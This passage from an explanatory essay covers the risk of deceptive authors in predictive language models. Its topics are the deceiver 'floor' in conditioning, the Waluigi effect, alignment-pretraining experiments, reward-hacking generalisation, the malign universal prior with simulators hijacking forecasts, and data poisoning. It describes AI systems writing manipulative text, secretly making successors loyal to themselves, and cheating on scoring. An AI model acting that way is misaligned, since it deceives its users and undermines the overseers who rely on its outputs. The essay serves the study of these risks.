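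Even that would test ability, not honesty. Berglund and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can infer which author to trust. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description without a source. In one version, these descriptions agreed with TechNews 75% of the time and with BusinessNews otherwise. When the researchers asked about the other 20 chatbots, GPT-3 gave TechNews's description 92% of the time, compared with 60% when the two sources were equally reliable.

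GPT-3 could learn which source to follow because it had 40 cases in which to compare the sources with other text. In the archive example, the paper's author appears only once, so there is no earlier work to show whether that author tells the truth.

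## When does a deceiver become a likelier author than an honest expert?

When the predictor has no other work by the author, it can only compare how common each kind of author is and how likely each would be to write such a paper. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that when almost no honest person could have written a document, an author who was initially very improbable may become the best explanation. The study's main concern is a powerful AI system that writes to mislead its readers.

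Its main example is a request for a full solution to the alignment problem, published one year from now. Honest researchers are very unlikely to finish by then, but a deceptive AI system could publish something that looks like a solution. The text would only have to manipulate people when a predictor showed it to them. The predictor wouldn't reproduce that text exactly, but its best guess might still do harm. This doesn't require a superhuman predictor, because even a human researcher's best attempt to write what a malicious superintelligence would write shouldn't be relied on.

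As with any unseen agent, a predictor can treat a malicious superintelligence as a possible author without having seen one in its training data, as long as it gives one some probability of existing. A document that is hard for humans to write raises that probability. According to the study, predictors should therefore start predicting the output of malicious superintelligences before anyone has built one.

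### A floor under improbable requests

Bayes' rule shows when the deceiver takes over. Let d be the prior probability that a deceiver exists, q the probability that it would produce the requested document, and h the probability that an honest author would. When d is small,

deceiver's share ≈ (d × q) / (d × q + h)

The table uses invented numbers, with d at 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that an honest author produces the document | Deceiver's share if it would certainly produce the document | Deceiver's share if it would do so once in 1,000 times |
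|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 9% |

The deceiver's prior is the same in every row, so its share grows only because an honest expert becomes less likely to produce the document. If the deceiver would certainly produce the document, its share reaches half when an honest expert's chance of producing it falls to 1 in 10,000. The prior sets this threshold, and a user who asks for a document that an honest expert is even less likely to produce will get the deceiver's text more often than not.

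Adding detail to the prompt can make this worse. Suppose the prompt includes an endorsement from a well-known mathematician, which helps to exclude a hoax. If only one in ten honest papers of this kind would have the endorsement, while a deceiver could always fake it, including it would raise the deceiver's share in the middle row from 50% to 91%.

To be certain of producing the document, a deceiver has to know in advance what users will ask for and arrange the evidence to match. *Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes that it can, but acknowledges in a footnote that the floor falls in proportion if the deceiver is less likely to do so. A deceiver could guess that people will ask for a solution to a famous problem, but would find it much harder to anticipate the exact opening pages of a paper on one theorem. If it would pick this document only once in 1,000 times, its share in the bottom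 row falls from 99% to 9%. Asking for something obscure helps only if it reduces the deceiver's chance of writing the document by more than it reduces honest authors' chance, since they are also less likely to choose an obscure topic.

The study also offers a counterargument, which is that the predictor may explain a surprising paper by a milder difference in the world, such as faster progress in the field. Suppose the field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being much further along than the archive suggests, and an honest author in such a field would produce the paper one time in 100. This adds another way for an honest author to have written the paper, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, ten times that of the honest route in the bottom row. The deceiver's share falls from 99% to 90% if it would certainly produce the paper, and from 9% to 0.9% if it would do so once in 1,000 times. A still harder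 theorem would not raise these shares much, as long as the more advanced field could prove it just as easily.

These are all the predictor's probabilities, and the user may misjudge them. The study suggests that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have built could be enough to make the prior probability of a deceiver quite high by the time anyone has a powerful predictor. It does not measure any of these probabilities. The argument shows that an ideal predictor has a floor, but not how high the floor is for a real one.

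### A character and its double

The deceiver so far has been a separate and very capable AI system. Asking for an honest expert may also produce another kind of deceiver. In *The Waluigi Effect mega post*, Nardo (2023) claims that training a language model to have a good property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. The effect is named after Waluigi, a Nintendo character who is the unfriendly double of the hero Luigi.

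Nardo argues, in part, that rules are evidence of rule-breaking. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants probably has members who discuss them. A reader who opens a novel and finds Bob denouncing croissants may guess that Bob secretly likes them and lives under a government that bans them. Heroes in fiction also tend to have opponents with the opposite traits.

Nardo also argues from description length. Most of the information in a character defines traits, such as what politeness is, and one more bit can set whether the character is polite or the opposite. If an honest expert takes 500 bits to describe, a dishonest double may take only a few more, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner. A double that behaves honestly until the right moment also needs a rule for recognising that moment. If the whole change takes 13 bits, the honest expert starts out about 8,000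 times as likely as the double.

Those odds don't depend on how hard the request is. A human double needs the same rare talent as the honest expert, so a harder proof makes both less likely by the same factor. The AI system in the floor argument becomes more likely relative to both as the proof gets harder because, if it exists, it would find the proof easy.

Nardo conjectures that a long conversation tends to end with the double in control. A rude reply shows that a character was never reliably polite, but a polite reply can't show that a character is sincere. A reader's comment under the post explains why the conjecture doesn't follow from this asymmetry. Suppose Luigi, the sincere character, always writes A, and Waluigi, his double, writes A or B with equal probability. If the two start out equally likely, each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, and ten in a row make them 1,024 to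 1. The chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the initial probability that the character is Waluigi.

Another comment partly supports the idea. A model that can take in only the last ten replies never reaches odds higher than 1,024 to 1 against Waluigi, so it always has a small chance of writing B. If Waluigi writes only B once he has revealed himself, the model will eventually write B and keep writing it. But after ten straight As, this takes about 2,000 more replies on average, and the wait doubles with each additional reply the model can take in. Nardo conceded in the comments that the change is not inevitable.

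The A's favour Luigi only because this Waluigi gives himself away half the time. A patient deceiver writes A, just as Luigi does, until something important is at stake, so no number of A's before then changes the odds between the two.

There was little evidence from real chatbots. Nardo pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 turned rude in some conversations and did not become polite again. One commenter reported that in informal tests ChatGPT went back to its usual manner after a single rule-breaking answer. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* objects that training for a simple property already in the data need not make its opposite easier to bring out.

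Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the effect. They treat a model as a combination of characters, each of which assigns its own probabilities to the possible outputs:

P(output) ∝ P₁(output)^β₁ × P₂(output)^β₂ × ... × Pₙ(output)^βₙ

The weights β add up to one. Suppose that training raises Luigi's weight but has to leave the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. The other characters' weights must then change to cancel most of Luigi's extra influence. Suppose also that Luigi pulls the output one way, Waluigi pulls it equally hard the other way, and a third character is neutral. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the overall shift can be at most 0.02, Waluigi's weight has to rise by at least 0.08. The neutral character's weight then has to fall by at least 0.18 to keep the total at one.

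The proof requires the overall behaviour to stay nearly fixed, but developers usually train a model to change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such characters inside any trained model.

### Choosing a safer request

A user can't remove a deceiver from the predictor's list of possible authors, but can try to ask for something an honest author is more likely to have written. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes several ways to do this.

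Setting the request in the past makes a deceiver less likely a priori, since a powerful AI system was less likely to exist in 2015 than it is now. This works best if the training data also stop early, because a model with information about later years may treat an altered 2015 as fiction, or as a past that a deceiver has tampered with. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

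Stopping the training data early leaves much less text to learn from. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for their 1913 model and Levine and colleagues used 260 billion for theirs, while large modern models train on trillions. An earlier date also makes the honest author less likely. If going back to 2015 makes the deceiver 100 times less likely but an honest proof 1,000 times less likely, the odds of a deceiver over an honest author rise tenfold.

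The user could instead describe a future in which nobody can build strong AI. The study's suggestions include a disaster that destroys chip factories, a severe solar flare, and a nuclear war that leaves enough researchers alive to keep working for decades. These events only have to be reasonably likely according to the predictor, not desirable. But a deceiver that already exists could fake the news of any of them, so they can't lower its share below the floor. They also make the request less probable. If the disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the researchers then have a 1 in 10 chance of success, the honest route is back at 1 in 10,000. If the deceiver from the table would certainly fake the whole story, the odds are even again.

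A related approach accepts that an AI system may be the author and tries to make it trustworthy. For example, the prompt could say that all the major laboratories have adopted a safe method. The user then has to know which methods are safe. If the predictor is confident that a method doesn't work, a report of its success is evidence that somebody made a mistake or is lying.

The user can also split the work into parts. Suppose a project needs four independent results, and an honest author has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each one. The chance of an honest author producing all four is 1 in 100 million, far below the floor, but asking for each separately keeps the deceiver's share at about 1% per request. However, the user can't put the first answer into the second prompt, because research that appears overnight is itself improbable. This rules out splitting for most projects in which each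 step builds on the last.

Many separate requests also give a deceiver many chances. If each of 100 runs has an independent 1% chance of coming from a deceiver, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The runs may not be independent. If the predictor's evidence already settles whether deceivers are common, and the 1% reflects only the user's uncertainty, then either all the runs come from deceivers or none do, and the chance that any do stays at 1%. Taking a majority vote could help when the runs differ, but only if a single answer from a deceiver can't do serious damage.

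The simplest remedy is to ask for less ambitious work. In the archive example, the user might ask for a useful lemma instead of the whole theorem. The study recommends listing requests from likely to unlikely, trying them in order, and stopping when the results no longer improve. Continuing past that point adds risk without improving quality, because the predictor can't produce work beyond its own ability. Knowing when to stop requires a reliable measure of quality, but a good deceiver would do well on any measure it could anticipate. The study concludes that no choice of condition can safely produce work beyond the reach of every conceivable human society.

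For a theorem, the user could also accept a proof from any author, as long as a computer can check it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* doubts that this would work in general, because most useful work doesn't come with a formal proof, and a text can still manipulate its readers.

### When machines are common authors

In 2023, strong AI authors were mostly a future concern. Now they exist, and AI-written text is common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four pages that a crawler could reach contained AI-generated text.

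Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July, a sample that includes both old and new pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite found AI had written most of the text in about half of new articles, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025.

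A predictor trained on this text can learn the concept of a capable machine author from it. This changes the floor argument, partly in the user's favor. In the hardest case in the table, an honest human has one chance in a million of producing the proof. If honest AI systems are also at work, and one of them would produce the proof one time in 100, then the probability assigned to a deceiver that would certainly produce it falls from 99% to about 1%, because there is now a much better honest explanation.

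The human's share also falls, to about 1 in 10,000, so the user has to give up on getting a human expert. The progress that makes honest machines more capable may also make the deceiver more probable. If the deceiver's prior rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its share goes back up to 50%. The original problem would also return if a request were too hard for any known AI system.

The proportion of capable machines that are honest therefore matters most. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as unsatisfying. If most future AI systems will be trustworthy, predicting their work is fairly safe, but the world was probably going to be safe anyway. The predictor fails if most of them will be untrustworthy, which is when people need it most.

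Developers could try to avoid the question by removing AI-written text from the training data. The predictor might then learn that its camera never records such text, and so always predict a human author, even if it has information about AI systems. But the filter would have to be almost perfect. If AI wrote one in four of a billion pages, a filter that catches 99% of the AI pages would still leave 2.5 million of them as evidence that the camera does record AI text.

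Existing detectors also mistake human writing for AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that one leading detector's uncorrected results show a substantial amount of AI text on pages from before commercial language models existed. Even a perfect filter for AI text might not be enough, because a powerful deceiver could persuade people to write what it wanted.

### What models read about machines

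Removing text written by AI would still leave plenty of text about AI, including science fiction and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. This text may affect what kind of machine a predictor expects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text.

One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed about 9% of the documents to exclude most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. One model's artificial documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, while the other's described systems that behaved well and explained why they had chosen not to misbehave.

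Each model then answered 4,174 questions as "an AI assistant", choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would help an AI system pursue its own aims. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

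| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had hardly any information about such situations, whereas the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The effect on the held-back questions is more impressive, since no documents had been written to match them. Going from 45% to 9% reduces the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight, or three bits.

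The difference also persisted after all four models had the same fine-tuning to make them helpful and safe. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The models with good examples averaged two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

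Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Similarly, Lee and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, bringing out a bad character and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the good character alone. But when Tice and colleagues instead added the bad examples near the end of the initial training, the harm could persist through fine-tuning.

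These results support the idea that a predictor's expectations about AI authors depend on how people write about AI. They are much weaker evidence about deceivers, because the models are small, the questions offer only two choices, and a competent deceiver would usually pick the acceptable one. A model could therefore score well by predicting either an honest assistant or a deceptive one that gives the answers its examiners want.

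*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes a more direct approach. Documents about well-behaved AI systems do not show the intended assistant at work, so the method adds first-person reflections, based on a written statement of values, to about 10% of the training documents. The aim is for the model to learn the assistant's character from the start instead of constructing it during fine-tuning.

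The documents a model is trained on may influence it less once it is rewarded for bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learn to cheat by exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, and then start to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers first trained a model on documents saying that such cheating was compatible with being a well-behaved AI system. The model then expressed that view even under hostile questioning, but it still misbehaved in unrelated situations. Putting the same message in the prompts during training largely prevented this wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their good examples did not stop unsafe behaviour from spreading after narrow training on it.

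## Does a preference for simple explanations give power to imagined simulators?

The deceivers discussed so far have been authors in our own world, such as an AI system that publishes a misleading proof. The simplicity prior also allows for deceivers outside our world, because some of the programs it gives weight to describe whole universes. If intelligent beings live in one of those universes, they might have reasons to influence a predictor in ours.

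The argument concerns the full form of Ray Solomonoff's prior. Imagine running every possible program on some fixed kind of computer. The predictor keeps only the programs whose output begins with the data so far, and weights each by its length as before. The prior probability of a string of data x is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

M(x) = sum of 2^-length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

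A program's weight is also the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the chance that a randomly written program prints x.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs that fit are short enough to matter. One repeats "01" forever and the other prints 0101 followed by only ones. Let their lengths be 10 and 13 bits, numbers invented for this example. The predictor drops an even shorter program that prints only zeros because it doesn't fit the data. The 10-bit program has eight times the weight of the 13-bit one, so the predictor gives the next digit an 8 in 9 chance of being zero.

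*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that these predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a program could compute those probabilities. But nobody can carry out the full calculation, because some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify them all. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that computable approximations exist but lose the guarantee of convergence.

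The prior also ignores running time. A program that runs for a trillion years has the same weight as one of equal length that finishes in a second, so life has plenty of time to evolve inside a program.

### How a short program could contain a deceiver

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the argument in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* ("universal prior" is another name for Solomonoff's prior). Xu (2020) gives a fuller version in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. People now call it the malign prior argument, and abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts that develop or dispute it.

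Xu first shows that the shortest program for a task may do it in a strange, indirect way. Suppose a version of the programming language Python required every letter of a command to be typed ten times, but left text inside quotation marks unchanged. Most programs would become much longer. But Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and type only that command the long way. Nearly every short program would then bypass any safety feature of the new language, making the feature useless.

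Simulating another universe could be a detour of this kind. Suppose we want to predict what someone will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes the most computation, but that program may have the shortest description, because the universe started out much simpler than the Earth. The program also needs instructions for finding the person's typing, and these may be long. Xu's fourth option is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours and output what the person types. If their universe is simple enough, this program may be the shortest.

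Describing a universe may not take many bits. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers have competed to write the shortest program for it, and the shortest Xu cites is 6 bytes. Xu guesses another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that would eventually produce intelligent life, and 2 for a rule that outputs the state of one cell at regular intervals. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody knows whether one that small could produce intelligent life.

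According to the rest of the argument, the inhabitants could, with unlimited time, work out their own physics and discover that a short program describes their universe. They could then influence the prior by choosing what to put in the places where such a program might read its output. They could also simulate other universes to find people who use the prior to make important decisions. If they copy the data those people have observed, a program that describes their universe will fit that data. At a moment that matters to them, they can output something else, and the predictor will return it as a forecast.

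Xu describes a version that people could try. One program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon would control the output. That program's description is too long to give it much weight, so simulators would look for places that are easier to describe.

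According to Xu, the simulators' program can be accurate at first and deceptive later without containing a rule about when to change. It contains the physics of their universe, and the inhabitants themselves come up with the plan. The honest expert's dishonest double, by contrast, needed extra bits for such a rule. The simulators' program still incurs a penalty because the inhabitants might not choose that plan, but according to Christiano, the penalty is only about 7 bits if they would adopt it with a probability of 1%.

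### The bits on each side

The table compares a plain explanation of our data with one that involves simulators, using invented numbers.

| What the program has to specify | Plain explanation | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 400 bits (ours) | 350 bits (theirs) |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits (our sensor) | 50 bits (a channel they control) |
| Which data to imitate | – | 250 bits |
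| Total | 700 bits | 650 bits |

Both explanations fit all the data so far, so only their lengths affect the odds. The simulator explanation is 50 bits shorter, which favors it by about a quadrillion to one, so the simulators would control the forecast almost completely. But if settling on our data takes the simulators 320 bits instead of 250, their explanation is 720 bits long. It is then 20 bits longer than the other explanation, and the odds are about a million to one against it.

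According to Christiano, the simulators can settle on our data with only 250 bits, when the plain explanation takes 700, because they search other universes for predictions worth influencing and pick one at random. Their program doesn't have to describe our data, so the number of bits it needs is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such predictions. With 250 bits, they can choose among 2^250 of them. The plain explanation has to specify our sensor among all the places in the universe, including those nobody cares about. If only one place in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the others shortens the description by about 50 bits.

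Xu adds that simulators would concentrate on people whose version of the prior happens to favour the simulators' universe, and guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion people fit this description. If one in 1,000 of those people's decisions is important enough to influence, the two restrictions together save 30 to 40 bits.

Cole Wyeth, who wrote one of the posts on abramdemski's list in 2025, argues instead that the simulators have to specify which universe they are imitating, so both explanations must include the bits for our physics. In the example, this adds 400 bits to the 400 for the simulators' own physics and channel. Even if finding our sensor then took no bits, the simulator explanation would total 800 bits, 100 more than the other. Wyeth doesn't give numbers for the real case and is unsure which explanation would be shorter, but thinks any advantage for the simulators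 can't be large.

The result therefore depends on quantities that nobody can compute. We don't have the shortest program for our physics, and the number of predictions that simulators would want to influence depends on what they value. People also disagree about what to count in each total. An error of 70 bits, about a tenth of either total in the table, would be enough to turn near certainty that the simulators control the forecast into near certainty that they don't.

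### Would the simulators know how to reach us?

Five years after Christiano's post, Michael Cohen objected in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the simulators could not find out how their universe produces its output. Cohen pictures the program as a machine that runs the universe on internal tapes and has a separate output tape it can only write to. Nothing on the output tape affects the universe, so the simulators inside the universe have no evidence about the rule that connects the two.

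In one of Cohen's examples, a small machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a zero, write a one or do nothing. There are 3^80 possible sets of instructions, so the chance of guessing the right one at random is about 1 in 2^127, or 127 bits. According to Cohen, the inhabitants of the simulated universe could infer only that their output must have matched somebody's data so far, or that person would have stopped running it. Their best chance of keeping it running would be to carry on as before.

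Christiano replied that the simulators don't have to guess a single output rule, because they could send the same message through many channels at once, for example by building a quadrillion cameras, arranging matter in star-sized clumps or controlling the most energetic events in their universe. The plain explanation also needs an output rule, and reading the magnetisation of part of a hard drive on a moving planet takes a lot of extra code. Christiano expects far more of the possible output rules to pick up a signal meant to be found than to pick up one ordinary camera.

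This is a good reply to the claim that the simulators have no chance, but it doesn't show that they would win. Cohen also proposed a rival program without agents, which picks out data that matter to decision-makers and predicts them directly. It would share the simulators' advantage in finding our data but would never turn against the user. Cohen then guessed how many bits each explanation would take, and gave a range for each guess. Cohen thought each guess had a 50% chance of ending up within its range after an hour's thought.

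| Requirement | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals appear | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't begun its output before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for simulators | 96 | 47–277 |
| Rival program with no agents | 30 | 18–100 |

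Cohen's best guesses favour the harmless program by 66 bits. The figures in each range most favourable to the simulators put them ahead by 53 bits. Christiano also disputed some of the guesses. Cohen assigned 20 bits to the two decisions together, implying that only about one civilisation in a million would try to deceive us this way, which Christiano found surprisingly low. Christiano also argued that any program that searches for important data would have a simpler counterpart that searches for a signal the simulators had planted.

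### Cost and motive

One objection in the discussion of X4vier's *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* is that searching through universes would take a lot of computing power and bring only a little influence over somebody's beliefs, shared with rivals who want the opposite. Simulating civilisations might prefer to use their computing power for things they value at home.

Christiano replied that the simulators could do the calculations once and send the results through many channels. If each civilisation gets little influence because so many are competing, manipulators already control most of the prior. He conceded that if good predictions of real data require an exact simulation of history, the amount of computation needed could make the prior harmless in practice.

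Rival simulators might also cancel each other out if equal numbers pushed a decision each way. Xu replies that one simple universe could outweigh the rest, since each extra bit in a universe's description halves its weight. And if 100 universes had equal weight, the inhabitants of each could choose to act with a 1% chance, so usually only a few would interfere with the same decision.

Another difficulty is that nobody can use Solomonoff's prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist points out that the beings inside the programs can't compute it either, and can't simulate anyone who does. One reply is that people can understand a predictor well enough to influence it without being able to run it. That may be true, but the predictor they influence would then be an approximation of the prior, and whether the argument works depends on which approximation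 people build.

Fear of manipulation could also remove the motive for it, because the simulators gain nothing if every civilisation refuses to rely on such predictors. Xu notes that the motive remains if even a few civilisations don't see the danger. One of them might have so much computing power that it starts making decisions with a close approximation of such a predictor as soon as someone thinks of the idea.

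### Charging for time

A speed prior tries to prevent the problem by penalising long calculations as well as long programs:

weight = 2^-(length + log2(running time))

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's penalty. In the first version of the example, the simulators' program led by 50 bits, so it would fall behind if it took more than 2^50 times as many steps as the plain one. It might well take that many, since life has to evolve, learn physics and study other universes before it can send anything.

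But the plain explanation would also be penalized, because it simulates our whole universe, which takes an enormous number of steps. Both might lose to a program that takes shortcuts, as weather forecasters do when they make predictions without simulating every atom. That would be welcome, but the winning program would no longer be a complete account of how the data arose. It might predict the past well and be wrong about an unfamiliar situation for reasons that have nothing to do with simulators.

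A fast program can still contain a slow part. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger about a program that first searches for a neural network and then uses it to sort data. Searching for a faster network might take more time than that network would save, so the fastest program overall may use a slower one. The slower network would have time for calculations its task doesn't need, including deceptive ones.

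Simulators might be able to influence a predictor that doesn't simulate their universe. In a comment on Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that a powerful predictor could reason about what simulators in general would want, as people do when they discuss this argument. Such reasoning might take very little time, so the danger could remain under a speed prior.

### Simulators without a simplicity prior

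Yudkowsky presents a slightly older version of the argument, which doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page last edited in March 2016. He credits Christiano with recognising the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI system designed to do what its programmers want, so it has to infer who is causing the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence might run so many copies of similar systems that the first system concludes it is probably one of them and treats the superintelligence as its programmer. No signal would have to travel between them, because the harm comes from the first system's model of what distant minds would do.

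According to Yudkowsky, imagined simulators gain power over a system only if three conditions hold. The system must reason about the causes of its observations. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about our part of the universe and to take its reasoning into account. Its goals must also depend on what it infers about its surroundings. He recommends building systems that don't think about distant superintelligences at all.

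In the comments on Arbital, Christiano calls it futile to try to stop sophisticated systems from considering an idea that people can think of. He is more hopeful that a system will learn from experience. A system that has expected a hundred times to find itself in a simulation, and been wrong every time, should stop expecting it. Yudkowsky answers that this corrects only false beliefs, but the superintelligence might really have made millions of copies.

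David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that Solomonoff's prior is not essential to the malign prior argument either. In his story, people deciding whether to go to war with aliens or accept their demands ask a superintelligent oracle which choice their president would approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the answer is war. But the oracle reasons that simulating a lone oracle at such a moment would take little computing power, so simulations probably outnumber the real cases. It concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' and would show it an approving president only if it advised surrender, so it predicts that the president would approve of surrender.

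Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million simulated cases for each real one, but the real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one. The real case then deserves 1,000 times as much weight as all the simulations together, even though the oracle is almost certainly in a simulation. Using expected values is sensible for someone making a decision, but it requires judging what matters, which a pure predictor doesn't do.

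In Matolcsi's version, the simulators gain influence by running many copies. With a simplicity prior, they can gain it from one copy in an easily described place, and extra copies may not help. Picking out one of a trillion identical copies takes about 40 bits, so each has a trillionth of the weight and the total stays the same. Wyeth made a similar point in reply to a comment about simulators who run a trillion copies.

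### A predictor that doesn't expect to be in a computer

Wyeth had doubted the argument because Solomonoff's prior seemed to describe correct reasoning. If correct reasoning leads us to think we are in a simulation, a predictor that takes the simulators' wishes into account is forecasting accurately, and nobody has misled it.

Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff's predictor doesn't assume at the start that it runs on a computer. Under its starting assumptions, its data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The plain explanation therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that makes predictions. An explanation that involves simulators avoids much of this added length, because simulators imitate only data that someone is using to make decisions. It gains an advantage by explaining something we should have taken for granted,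 since anything that predicts our world from within must be part of it.

Suppose that 60 of the 300 bits for locating our sensor only specify that it is attached to a predictor. If the predictor took that for granted, the plain explanation would need 640 bits instead of 700. The simulators have already used this information to choose their targets, so the explanation that involves them would still need 650. It would be 10 bits longer than the plain explanation instead of 50 bits shorter.

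Wyeth compares the simulators' advantage to a poor argument for God, that a thinking being probably made us because it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock. He now thinks the malign prior argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. One reason is that the simulator hypothesis loses weight whenever the simulators could have interfered and didn't. If they had a 50% chance of acting at each important moment, the hypothesis would lose ten bits of weight after ten moments without interference. It would lose none, however, if the simulators were waiting for one particular decision.

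A predictor that includes itself in its model of the world might avoid this mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a mathematical framework for systems that learn alongside other agents, using a Solomonoff prior over whole universes. But this prior doesn't by itself exclude universes that contain simulators.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that even a predictor that knows it is part of the physical world may predict a message chosen by aliens if most of the places that match its observations are simulations the aliens control. Telling the predictor to ignore simulations may not help, because the aliens could make real planets ("zoos") that resemble natural ones and control what happens there at the important moment.

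### Could this happen in a neural network?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the term "anthropic capture" for the danger that a predictor infers that a simulation generated its training data. The predictor might then predict that the simulators will suddenly change the world, or whatever else they would want it to predict.

This could happen because the predictor assigns simulations a high probability from the start, or because a user's request makes them more likely. An improbable event, such as a lucky result from a random number generator, is easy to arrange in a simulation. The probability of being in a simulation therefore limits how improbable a request can safely be, just as the probability of a deceptive AI system does. Ending the archive in 2015 makes a deceptive AI system less likely to exist, but it doesn't help against simulators, who can simulate 2015 as easily as any other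 year. Further observations don't help either, since they could all occur in a simulation.

The answer depends largely on how the predictor represents its camera. If it represents the camera as the particular process by which people wrote papers and someone collected them, it has no reason to predict what a simulated archive would contain. Solomonoff's method instead treats the camera as unknown and considers every process that could have produced the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses the hope that a trained model might never represent simulations, because doing so wouldn't improve its predictions in training. But a model that learned to search very generally for explanations would consider them anyway. The paper concludes that researchers would probably have to look inside the model to find out whether it considers simulations.

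Training a neural network also favours some explanations over others. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a network to data implicitly uses the wrong prior, so the network generalises in ways that we don't endorse. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the malign prior argument to networks too. Kosoy thinks that any sufficiently powerful system is at risk if it favours simple explanations, scores them by how well they account for its own observations, and can work out what simulators in other universes would want.

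Today's language models seem very different from the predictor in the original argument. A model does limited calculation for each token, so it can't simulate a universe until life evolves. It could consider simulators only by reasoning about them in general terms, as Kosoy suggests, and it can do more of this when it reasons in writing. Its training text may well include posts about the malign prior argument, but a model that can explain the argument needn't give simulators any weight when it continues a proof. None of the writers in this debate reports a trained model that changed a prediction because it had inferred simulators, and Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in practice, at least for some time.

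## Can planted evidence make a model believe in an agent who is not there?

People can mislead a model just by publishing false documents, whereas no one has observed a simulator in another universe manipulating a predictor. Researchers use the term "data poisoning" for placing false or harmful material where a developer will collect it for training.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried a harmless version. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she also invented a researcher and a university, because AI systems give weight to both as sources. She then mentioned the disease in blogs and in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

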